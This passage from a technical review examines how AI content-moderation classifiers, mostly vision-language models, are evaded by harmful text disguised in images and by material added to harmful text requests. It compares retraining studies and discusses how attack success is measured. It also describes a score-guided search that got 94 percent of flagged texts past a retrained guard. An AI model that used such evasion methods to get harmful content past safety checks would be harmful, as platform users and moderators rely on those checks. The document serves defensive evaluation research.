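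*SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why models miss hidden characters. When the characters were plain, nearly all of the regions that a CLIP encoder attended to most lay on them. That share fell to 60 percent when a detailed background hid the characters, and recovered to 88 percent after the researchers blurred and shrank the image. Giving Qwen3-VL-8B several versions processed in this way, along with the original, raised its recognition of hidden characters from 13 to 84 percent without retraining. The model can evidently read the characters once the fine texture is gone. If the early layers respond mainly to texture, the later ones may receive too little information about the larger shape to reconstruct it.

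Developers who freeze the encoder during fine-tuning, as Mistral did with Shieldstral, leave unchanged the layers that mattered most in the CamHarmTI experiment.

### SmuggleBench

Li, Ma and colleagues tested a wider range of disguises. Their benchmark, SmuggleBench, has 1,700 images of nine types. The researchers took some of the images from online communities and generated others. Three people checked each image, and the researchers kept it only if at least two agreed on an unambiguous reading.

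In six of the types, the text is hard for a model to extract because it is tiny, partly covered, low-contrast, handwritten, heavily stylised or formed by a generated scene. The generated scenes, which Li, Ma and colleagues call AI illusions, closely resemble CamHarmTI's scene words.

The remaining types contain text that a model can often read but fails to recognise as harmful. The message may be surrounded by a lot of irrelevant text, look like part of an everyday object such as a receipt, or require the viewer to solve a visual puzzle.

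Besides ASR, the study reports the text extraction rate (TER), which is the share of images whose harmful text the model transcribes:

$$\text{TER}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big(C_i\subseteq T_i\big)$$

$C_i$ is the set of characters in the harmful message, $T_i$ is the set of characters in the model's response, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if every character in $C_i$ is also in $T_i$ and 0 otherwise. TER can be too generous for short messages because sets ignore order, so a response containing "milk" would count as a transcription of "kill". It can also be too strict for long messages, because a single missing character counts as a complete failure.

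Among the unmodified models, GPT-5 wrongly passed 98.6 percent of the images and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84.5 percent. In a smaller test of more than two dozen models, Claude Opus 4.5 did best but still passed 82 percent.

### Retraining on SmuggleBench

For the retraining experiment, Li, Ma and colleagues added 1,700 harmless images from the web. They split the whole collection evenly into training and test sets, with every type in both, and updated all the parameters of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives percentages, and its last column is a minimum calculated from the published figures.

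| Disguise | Passed as safe (ASR) | Transcribed (TER) | Flagged without transcription, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny text | 98.1 → 2.4 | 26.5 → 44.6 | 53.0 |
| Partly covered text | 94.3 → 16.0 | 14.2 → 24.1 | 59.9 |
| Low contrast | 99.0 → 24.5 | 3.1 → 4.6 | 70.9 |
| Handwriting | 87.5 → 5.8 | 24.0 → 29.3 | 64.9 |
| Stylised text | 95.6 → 8.9 | 13.5 → 17.4 | 73.7 |
| AI illusions | 97.0 → 15.4 | 0.0 → 9.0 | 75.6 |
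| Mass of other text | 91.7 → 25.0 | 36.2 → 61.7 | 13.3 |
| Everyday objects | 97.6 → 4.8 | 59.5 → 72.6 | 22.6 |
| Visual puzzles | 93.8 → 18.8 | 45.8 → 51.0 | 30.2 |
| Average | 95.0 → 13.5 | 24.8 → 34.9 | 51.6 |

The retrained model flagged 84.6 percent of the AI illusions and fully transcribed 9.0 percent. Even if it flagged every image it transcribed, it must have flagged at least 75.6 percent of the illusions without fully transcribing them.

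The averages give each type equal weight, although the benchmark has four times as many AI illusions as visual puzzles. If every image counted equally, the final ASR would still be about 13 percent, but the final TER would drop from 35 to about 27 percent.

The false positive rate also rose, from 1.6 to 8.2 percent, or from about 14 to 70 of the 850 harmless images in the test. On a platform where almost every image is harmless, an increase of that size would produce many more false alarms.

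### Step-by-step prompting

Li, Ma and colleagues also tried having a model reason before answering. They used Qwen3-VL-235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as the model they retrained. They prompted it to look for strange textures or tiny details, transcribe all the text, consider hidden meanings and then give a verdict.

The ASR fell from 90.4 to 83.2 percent, while the TER rose from 31.1 to 32.8 percent and the FPR rose from 1.5 to 4.2 percent. The model improved most on visual puzzles, where the ASR fell from 91 to 76 percent, which makes sense because solving them takes reasoning. For AI illusions, the ASR stayed at 99 percent, and the model transcribed none of them.

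Retraining the smaller model lowered the attack success rate by about 12 points for each point it added to the false positive rate, while prompting the larger model lowered it by fewer than 3. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the retrained model had been trained on the same nine types and the larger model had not. Nobody has tried the same prompt on the smaller model, before or after retraining.

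Models designed to reason at length didn't do better either. In the smaller test, the "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-235B passed 94 percent of the images, compared with 89 percent for the ordinary version.

### Recognising the disguise or reading the message

Li, Ma and colleagues found that ASR fell by 81.5 points while TER rose by only 10.1. They infer from this that the model "primarily overfits to the stylistic features" of disguised images.

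A gap between the two measures could have other causes. Before retraining, the model transcribed 25 percent of the images but flagged only 5 percent, so at least 20 percent were transcribed but not flagged. Retraining could have taught the model that those messages were harmful, which would lower the ASR without raising the TER. This would explain at most part of the gap, because after retraining the model flagged 86.5 percent of the images but transcribed only 35 percent.

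Partial reading may explain some of the rest. A model that makes out one slur in a long sentence has a good reason to flag the image, but its partial reading counts as a failure under the TER. The training answers, which the paper doesn't describe, could also matter. If they contained only a verdict, the model had no practice in writing down what it saw.

Still, the model could easily do well in training by recognising the disguise, because every disguised image was harmful and the harmless images were ordinary pictures from the web. The researchers had also made all the AI illusions and low-contrast images themselves, so the model could have relied on traces left by their software, much as Muneer and Woo's classifier could have learned to recognise the generators of its unsafe images.

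If every disguised training image is unsafe, a model can reduce its loss almost to zero by recognising the disguise and confidently answering "unsafe", so learning to read the message would barely help. If half of the disguised images had harmless messages, a model that detected only the disguise could do no better than assign "unsafe" a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. To reduce the loss further, it would have to learn something about the message.

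The inference is therefore most convincing for AI illusions and low-contrast text, where the model flagged most images and transcribed very few. It is weaker for messages within a mass of other text, where the TER rose by 25 points and the model flagged at least 13 percent of the images without transcribing the message. "Overfits" may also be the wrong word, since overfitting normally means doing badly on new images, and this model did well on new images of all nine types. The researchers didn't hold out a type, so it is unknown whether the model would fail on a tenth.

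### Why one model learned to read

Both groups started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which could read almost none of the hidden scene words before retraining, so the starting model doesn't explain the difference between the two studies.

One likely reason is the difference in which parameters were trained. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained only the encoder, so any improvement had to come from changes in the visual features. Li, Ma and colleagues also trained the language model, which could learn to answer "unsafe" whenever the existing features resembled those of a disguised image.

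The training examples also differed. CamHarmTI supplied 500 scene words, each a single word in large, bold letters, while SmuggleBench supplied about 200 AI illusions with Chinese and English messages that could be longer than one word. Li, Zhou and colleagues mention no harmless posts in their training set. If there were none, the correct verdict was the same for every example, and the model mainly had to learn to identify the hidden word.

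Resolution probably matters for some types. Li, Ma and colleagues limited training images to 262,144 pixels, the area of a 512 × 512 image, which could easily make tiny text unreadable. This limit explains the failure on AI illusions poorly, since shrinking an image tends to make hidden words easier for a model to detect.

CamHarmTI and SmuggleBench also use different metrics. CamHarmTI measures whether a model recognises one word, while SmuggleBench measures whether a response includes every character of a message. This difference may explain part of the gap between 89 and 9 percent, but probably not all 80 points, especially since the character rule is lenient for short messages.

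An experiment by Tu and colleagues gives reason not to credit any single factor. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on 2,500 images with hidden digits, letters and Chinese characters, so the task was purely to read. Recognition on new images of the same kind rose only from 11.6 to 22.9 percent. They used LoRA and went through the data twice, which may have been too little training. The model also had to distinguish 232 different characters, including ones as similar as 6 and 8.

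The simplest next test would be to retrain only the encoder on SmuggleBench, or to run each group's retrained model on the other's images. Neither test appears to have published results.

### Equally disguised harmless images

Neither study includes a control set of images that use the same disguises to hide harmless messages, so neither establishes whether its model learned to recognize harmful content or only the disguise. A model that responds only to the disguise would flag harmful and harmless images equally often. The SmuggleBench model flagged 84.6 percent of AI illusions that hide harmful messages. If it also flagged 80 percent of illusions that hide a greeting or a shop's name, it would have shown almost no ability to tell the messages apart. If it flagged 5 percent of the harmless ones, it would have learned a great deal about content, regardless of how well it could transcribe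 the messages.

For some disguises, an operator might not mind the difference. Few people upload landscapes that hide words, so a platform could send all of them to human reviewers. But handwriting, small print and pages of dense text are common. The harmless images in SmuggleBench presumably include some of these, but an overall FPR of 8.2 percent doesn't show how often the model flags harmless handwriting, for example.

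Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran this control on a narrower problem in *Hate in Plain Sight*. They produced 1,571 images that hide slurs or hate symbols in ordinary scenes, combined them with about 1,500 similar images that hide harmless content, such as digits, an apple or a chair, and trained CLIP to separate the two groups. They compared a simple classifier on top of CLIP with prompt learning, the method behind Q16, and tried each with CLIP frozen and with CLIP updated. The table gives accuracy in percent.

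| Method | CLIP frozen | CLIP updated |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 62.2 | 82.3 |
| Prompt learning | 63.7 | 93.8 |

The best version caught 94.7 percent of the hateful images. Its precision of 93.1 percent implies that it flagged about 7 percent of the harmless illusions. A classifier can therefore learn to separate hidden hate from other hidden content when its training data include both. The results also support the CamHarmTI finding that the encoder has to change.

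But the hateful images contain only 62 messages, each in up to 30 scenes. Qu, Yang and colleagues don't mention keeping any message out of training, so the classifier may have memorised the 62 shapes. They warn that the dataset may be too small for training and could lead to overfitting.

Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, used the same hateful images but split them by message, so the test messages did not appear among the training images. Their system keeps CLIP frozen and changes what it sees. It makes seven views of each picture, including blurred, high-contrast and outline versions, and compares them with the same views of known slurs, symbols and digits. The match between image $x$ and known message $j$ is

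$$S_j(x)=\tau\sum_{k=1}^{7}\alpha_k(x)\,\big\langle z_x^{(k)},z_j^{(k)}\big\rangle,$$

where $z_x^{(k)}$ and $z_j^{(k)}$ are the vectors for view $k$, the weight $\alpha_k(x)$ reflects how useful that view is for this image, and $\tau$ is a scaling factor. A separate part of the system uses the weighted views to decide whether the image is harmful.

Balanced accuracy was 93.2 percent, compared with 79.5 percent for a version that used only the original view. The full system passed 90.6 percent of the harmless images, but that rate is based on only about 180 test results, judging by the published error counts. All of the harmless images hid digits, and telling a digit from a swastika is easier than telling a slur from an innocent word of the same length. The system also needs a library of known messages, and Chen and Soydaner report that it does worse on unfamiliar families of symbols.

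Chen and Soydaner's results show that a test without harmless disguised images can be misleading. Qu, Yang and colleagues had found that blurring an image and increasing its contrast raised GPT-4o's detection of hidden hate from 3 to 70 percent, but they tested only hateful images. When Chen and Soydaner applied single filters of this sort with CLIP and included harmless digits, balanced accuracy was at most about 60 percent, not far above chance. GPT-4o might have done better than CLIP, but a filter that makes hidden hate easier to detect can also cause many false alarms.

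### Disguises missing from the training data

Tu and colleagues came closest to testing a retrained VLM on a held-out type. After fine-tuning their model on hidden characters, they gave it images from other collections:

| Hidden content | Before | After fine-tuning | Blurring and shrinking, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, as in training | 11.6 | 22.9 | 77.9 |
| Animals | 33.5 | 31.5 | 92.5 |
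| Clothing | 8.5 | 12.0 | 48.0 |
| Digits from another collection | 17.5 | 19.0 | 90.5 |
| Harmful messages and symbols | 1.0 | 1.5 | 25.0 |

Fine-tuning barely changed recognition of anything outside the training set. But the model also learned little about the characters it trained on, so this isn't strong evidence that a successful retraining would fail to transfer. The same test would be more informative on the CamHarmTI model, which improved much more.

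Processing the image helped with every kind of hidden content but left three quarters of the harmful patterns unrecognised. It also quadruples the number of images the model has to process. An operator could both retrain the encoder and give it blurred copies, but these studies don't include that combination.

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), published in September, describes a new disguise that places one layer of text on top of another in an image. People can read both layers, but VLMs read only one. Neither CamHarmTI nor SmuggleBench has such a category, so these images could serve as a held-out test for both retrained models.

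## How gains in robustness are measured and reported

A robustness score depends on which images researchers count, which attacks they try and what they compare the result with. Studies differ on all three, so a lower attack success rate (ASR) in one paper than in another doesn't necessarily mean a more robust classifier. For example, the models retrained on CamHarmTI and SmuggleBench might look much weaker if they were tested on a disguise missing from their training data.

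### Which images count

Suppose a classifier catches 80 of 100 unsafe images. Someone then alters all 100, and 20 of the 80 slip through. If the 20 images it originally missed still pass, the ASR over all attack images is 40 percent. Counting only the images that the classifier caught before the alteration gives 20 out of 80, or 25 percent. If $m$ is the share missed beforehand and $a$ is the share of caught images that the alteration gets through, then

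$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}}=m+(1-m)\,a.$$

An operator who wants to know how much harmful material gets past the classifier needs $\text{ASR}_{\text{all}}$, while a researcher studying the effect of the alteration itself needs $a$.

Better recall on unaltered images lowers $\text{ASR}_{\text{all}}$ even if the alteration works as well as before. If retraining cuts $m$ from 20 to 5 percent and $a$ stays at 25 percent, $\text{ASR}_{\text{all}}$ falls from 40 to 29 percent. $\text{ASR}_{\text{all}}$ can even fall while $a$ rises. For example, the retrained classifier might catch 95 of 100 unaltered images instead of 80, but only narrowly catch the 15 new ones. If the alteration gets 12 of those through, along with the same 20 as before, $\text{ASR}_{\text{all}}$ falls from 40 to 37 percent, while $a$ rises from 25 to 34 percent.

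*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that papers differ on whether the model must classify the original image correctly for an attack to count. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple transformations changed some verdicts of three commercial image-moderation services from unsafe to safe. It counts only images that a service flagged before the alteration. Using each service's own first verdict as the baseline keeps disagreements about policy out of the result, but a harmless picture that the service wrongly flagged counts as a successful attack if the altered version passes.

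SmuggleBench uses the attack success rate (ASR) over all attack images. Li, Ma and colleagues had little choice for 1,100 of the 1,700 images, because they collected them already disguised and had no unaltered versions to test.

### How many tries, and who decides

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published comparison of two attacks on a language model. The attack with an 89 percent success rate got 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while the attack with a 31 percent success rate got a single response. If one response has a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses succeeds 98 percent of the time. The two rates therefore don't show which attack is better. The paper also found that attack success rate is often defined ambiguously and that published code often leaves out the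 calculation.

An image classifier usually gives the same file the same score every time, so uploading a rejected file again doesn't help, but each altered version is a new try. If each version has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40 percent. The second figure matters more for a platform that allows unlimited uploads.

Someone also has to decide whether an altered image is still harmful. If blurring has made a wound unrecognisable, passing the picture isn't a mistake. Researchers often leave such decisions to an automatic judge, whose errors then affect the ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected result as

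$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=r\alpha+w(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $r$ is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $w$ is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

In one example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both, yet the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 60 percent for the first system and 46 percent for the second. For the first system, the judge counts 90 percent of successful attacks ($r$) and 30 percent of failed ones ($w$) as successes. For the second, it counts 76 and 16 percent. The same could happen when comparing one classifier before and after retraining. If the pictures that get past the retrained version are mostly degraded, the judge may make different mistakes on them.

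### Random splits and held-out attack types

A random split of known attacks, like the one Li, Ma and colleagues used, tests whether a model can handle new images of the attack types it trained on. A good result rules out memorisation of individual images, but the model could still be relying on a shortcut that works equally well in both halves of the data. The split also doesn't test how the model handles other attack types.

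Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a model only with the attack used in its training, because the model may have learned to resist only that attack. They think this applies even to the strongest known attack, since a different one may work better against a model trained to resist it.

Holding out a whole attack type from training is a harder test. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tried new kinds of attack on defended ImageNet classifiers and found that the defences provided "little robustness". Those were conventional image classifiers, so the result is a reason to run the test on VLMs but doesn't predict how they would do.

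With nine types of disguise, a developer could train nine models, leaving out a different type each time. The nine results would show which disguises the classifier can handle without training on them. An average would hide much of this, since a classifier that catches every image from eight types and none from the ninth still has an average ASR of only 11 percent. Results also depend on how similar the types are. A model trained on stylised lettering has a better chance with handwriting than with words formed by a landscape.

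### Adaptive attacks

Real evaders can watch what gets through and adjust, but even an attack type held out of training is fixed before the test begins. In an adaptive attack, the tester knows how the defence works and looks for whatever defeats it. Carlini and colleagues call testing against adaptive attacks the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence.

Random testing can miss failures that an attacker could find. If a system fails on average once in a billion random inputs, a test with a million random inputs has less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it deliberately may find it quickly.

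A successful adaptive attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is only evidence of robustness, because the tester may have made a mistake or given up too early. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend some basic checks. Allowing larger changes should raise the ASR, and with no limit on the changes it should reach 100 percent. If either check fails, the attack is probably flawed. Muneer and Woo's results fail a similar check, because four tries sometimes succeeded less often than one.

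When testers use several attacks, they should combine the results image by image. Separate averages for each attack, like those in SafeVision's test, don't show how often an evader who can choose among the attacks would succeed.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives an idea of how large the difference can be, although it concerns text-based AI agents. Several defences with a low ASR on a fixed set of attacks had an ASR of up to 50 percent against adaptive ones. The fixed test had 420 cases, while the adaptive test used 40 that the researchers describe as vulnerable, so the choice of cases may account for part of the gap.

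### Comparisons with equal amounts of data

None of these tests can tell a developer whether the difficult examples caused the improvement. For that, the developer needs an ablation, which means training another version without them. Simply removing them also makes the training set smaller, which was a weakness of the BADG comparison for ShieldGemma 2. A better design has three versions:

| Version | Training images | ASR (%) |
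|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 ordinary | 40 |
| B | 100,000 ordinary and 5,000 difficult | 30 |
| C | 105,000 ordinary | 33 |

In this invented example, comparing A with B suggests that adding the difficult images lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 10 points. Version C shows that any 5,000 extra images would have lowered it by 7 points, so the other 3 points come from the images' difficulty. The developer should also set each version's threshold so that all three have the same false positive rate (FPR).

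A fourth version could include harmless images with the same alterations or disguises, to check that the classifier doesn't just flag anything that looks altered.

### Confidence intervals and repeated runs

A confidence interval shows how much a result might vary with a different sample of test images. For $k$ successes in $n$ independent tests, with $\hat p=k/n$ and $z=1.96$, the 95 percent Wilson interval is

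$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If none of 75 attacks succeeds, the confidence interval for the attack success rate runs from 0 to 5 percent, so a perfect score on a small test doesn't prove that a classifier is secure. SmuggleBench's test half has only about 50 visual puzzles, and the retrained model passed about 9 of them. The interval for visual puzzles is roughly 10 to 31 percent, which is too wide to rank them against most of the other disguises.

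The formula assumes independent tests, but tests on altered copies of one photograph aren't independent. Qu and colleagues' experiment with artistic styles and image grids used 153 variants of 17 photographs, an average of 9 per photograph. If the results for variants of the same photograph had a correlation of 0.5, the 153 variants would provide only about as much information as 31 independent images.

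Researchers can often learn more by testing the classifier on the same images before and after retraining. Suppose the number of attacks that get past it falls from 40 to 30 out of 100. If the retrained classifier catches 10 attacks it used to miss and misses none it used to catch, a change that lopsided would occur by chance only about 0.2 percent of the time. If it catches 25 it used to miss but misses 15 it used to catch, the chance is about 15 percent. An operator would also want to look at those 15 images, because the classifier got worse at detecting them.

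Training is partly random because the program shuffles the examples and usually starts some of the LoRA weights at random values. A confidence interval for one trained model doesn't cover the resulting variation between training runs, so the developer has to train several times with different random seeds and publish the spread of the results.

### What the studies tested

The table covers six classifiers whose developers reported a gain from retraining or described their classifier as robust.

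| Study | Main measure | Test images | Held-out attack type | Adaptive attack | Equal-data comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, PerspectiveVision | Accuracy on images classified correctly before the attack | Images with optimised pixel changes | Yes, no attacked images in training | Standard attacks on the finished model | No |
| *ShieldGemma 2* | Precision, recall and F1 | New images from the training pipeline, and relabelled UnsafeBench images | No | No | Borderline images removed, no replacement mentioned |
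| Muneer and Woo | ASR with one and four tries | Mostly prompt attacks, and the attack family used in training | Prompt attacks only | No | No |
| *SafeVision* | Accuracy | Three mild alterations | Mild alterations only | No | No |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues, CamHarmTI | Words recognised and posts flagged | The three disguises used in training | No | No | No |
| Li, Ma and colleagues, SmuggleBench | ASR over all attack images, and FPR | Random half of nine disguises | No | No | No |

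The evaluation of PerspectiveVision comes closest to an adaptive test, because Qu and colleagues computed the pixel changes for the finished model. But they used standard attacks and a single, small limit on the size of the changes, and Carlini and colleagues consider existing attacks with default settings insufficient.

ShieldGemma 2, Muneer and Woo, and SmuggleBench report their main results as single percentages, with no confidence intervals or repeated training runs. CamHarmTI and SafeVision also report single percentages. Among the defences covered so far, AEIOU has the clearest adaptive test before and after retraining, but it filters prompts and does not process images.

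### The cost of false alarms

SmuggleBench's test set is half attacks and half harmless images. On a real platform, attacks would be far rarer. Suppose a platform receives a million images, of which 1,000 are attacks and the rest are harmless. Applying the published rates gives the following results:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, of 1,000 | 50 | 865 |
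| Harmless images flagged, of 999,000 | About 16,000 | About 82,000 |
| Share of flagged images that are attacks | 0.3% | 1.0% |

For every million uploads, retraining catches 815 more attacks and causes about 66,000 more false alarms, or about 81 for each additional attack caught. If a reviewer takes ten seconds per image, those false alarms add about 183 hours of work.

If attacks make up a share $\pi$ of all images, the number of extra false alarms per extra catch is

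$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\Delta\text{FPR}}{\Delta\text{recall}}.$$

For SmuggleBench, the second fraction is 6.6/81.5, or about 0.08. If 1 image in 100 is an attack, retraining would add about 8 false alarms for each extra attack caught. If 1 in 10 is an attack, it would add fewer than one. The retrained model could therefore be impractical for screening every upload but useful for checking pictures that users have reported. At 1 attack in 1,000 images, retraining is worthwhile only if missing an attack is more than 81 times as harmful as a false alarm.

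These figures are approximate. The retrained model flagged about 70 of 850 harmless images, which gives an interval of 6.5 to 10.2 percent for its false positive rate, or about 65,000 to 102,000 false alarms on the platform. The platform's harmless images might also be easier or harder to classify than the web images in the test.

A fairer comparison would hold the false positive rate constant. If the retrained model gives scores, its developer could raise the threshold until the false positive rate returned to 1.6 percent, then measure the attack success rate again. Any remaining improvement would come from separating attacks from harmless images more accurately rather than from flagging more of both.

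Attackers can also cause false alarms deliberately. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that altered harmless images can trigger false alarms in safety classifiers that read images and text. A false positive rate measured only on unaltered images doesn't capture this risk.

### Fuller reporting on a text-only guard

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, October 2026), a study of text classifiers, includes many of the tests missing from the table. Kanwat retrained Mistral's Shieldstral, using it only on text, to resist attacks that add material to a harmful request. The main defence was to train the classifier to score the whole text at least as high as the original classifier had scored the text's most harmful part.

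Kanwat kept whole families of attacks out of training, along with some of the wording used in them. For comparison, Kanwat used plain adversarial training, with the same kinds of attacked examples and ordinary "safe" or "unsafe" labels. The table gives percentages, with ranges showing the results of two training runs. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only texts that the classifier flagged before the attack.

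| Measure | Original classifier | Main defence | Plain adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, held-out attack families | 85.1 | 1.2–2.0 | 0.9–1.1 |
| ASR, held-out families and wording | 75.0 | 0.8–1.6 | Not tested |
| Recall without an attack | 47.1 | 46.4–46.7 | 83.3–84.6 |
| FPR without an attack | 5.9 | 5.2–5.3 | 12.6–14.9 |
| Harmless requests flagged, XSTest | 6.7 | 2.7–5.3 | 8.0–10.7 |
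| Harmless requests flagged, OR-Bench | 51.5 | 52.0–54.3 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Harmless text with harmful material added, flagged | 100 | 100 | 8.0–8.6 |

XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless requests that safety systems tend to reject, so they measure over-refusal.

Plain adversarial training achieves an ASR at least as good as the main defence's, but it has a serious flaw. When the added material was itself harmful (last row), the plainly trained classifier flagged only about 8 percent of the texts. It had apparently learned to ignore the addition instead of judging it. An image classifier that flags every hidden message would have the opposite problem. To detect either problem, the developer needs a test in which the presence of an attack no longer predicts the correct answer in the usual way.

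The low ASR also excludes the harmful texts that the classifier misses without an attack, and Shieldstral caught only 47 percent of them all in that setting. If the texts it missed would also pass when attacked, the ASR over all harmful texts falls from about 88 to about 54 percent, rather than from 75 to about 1 percent.

#### Targets set in advance

Kanwat wrote down predictions before the tests and published a list of the outcomes, including the failures. One target was an ASR of no more than 10 percent for a version of the defence that also marks where the submitted text begins and ends, and the result was 0.9 percent. Kanwat also predicted that plain adversarial training would either do worse on held-out attacks or flag more harmless text with an unusual layout. That prediction was wrong, but Kanwat acknowledges that 380 of the 500 harmless texts in the layout test had also appeared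 in training.

The target for ordinary performance was a loss of no more than 0.01 in AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one. The measured loss was 0.010, but the interval ran from a loss of 0.041 to a gain of 0.021, so Kanwat reports that the test did not confirm that the target was met. Many papers would have described the same result as no significant loss, which sounds much stronger than it is when the test is too small to detect a loss.

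Kanwat discloses adding the held-out wording and the most successful adaptive attack after seeing a first round of test results. Choosing tests at that stage can bias a study, although the added attack made the defence look worse.

#### One classifier, two very different scores

Kanwat then ran adaptive attacks on 50 texts that the original classifier flagged. A search through fixed attack forms got 4 of them past the main defence. A search guided by the classifier's score got 47 through, or 94 percent, with an interval of 84 to 98 percent. A third attack used the model's internals. At least one of the three attacks succeeded on 49 of the 50 texts. The same classifier has an attack success rate of 1 or 2 percent on held-out attacks, but 94 percent against an attacker who can see its scores.

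Part of this contrast arose because all the held-out families shared a structural feature with nearly all of the training attacks, and most of the winning attacks lacked it. Testing on a held-out family provides little evidence about whether a classifier can resist attacks without the features that family shares with the training data.

Kanwat also checked whether the remaining weakness came from the kind of attack under study. The guided search still got 26 of the 50 texts past the main defence with only harmless text added, so about half of the successes may reflect a more general weakness that the retraining wasn't designed to fix. The attacker could query the classifier up to 300 times per text and see its exact score. A service that returns only a verdict and limits queries might do better, but Kanwat didn't test that.

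The confidence intervals probably understate the uncertainty too. For the original classifier, the interval around 75 percent is 74 to 76, about what 7,200 independent tests would give. That is probably too narrow, because all of the attacks used the same 297 harmful texts. The two training runs of the main defence differed by 0.8 points, but the interval for the version with boundary markers, which Kanwat trained only once, is 0.4 points wide. Without the second run of the main defence, a reader could easily have mistaken such an interval for the full uncertainty.

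False alarms on harmless text with harmless material added varied widely between classifiers. Shieldstral flagged 0.7 percent of these texts after retraining, up from 0.2 percent. When Kanwat applied the same defence to a small version of Llama Guard 3, the model's attack success rate fell from 82.0 to 2.5 percent, but its false alarm rate rose from 2.4 to 22.5 percent. Kanwat doesn't know why false alarms rose so much more than in Shieldstral.

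None of these results applies to images, which Kanwat excluded from the study. The main defence depends on dividing a text into passages and scoring each one separately. Faint noise spread over a whole picture has no harmful passage to score, and a word hidden in the shapes of a landscape can't be separated from the scene.
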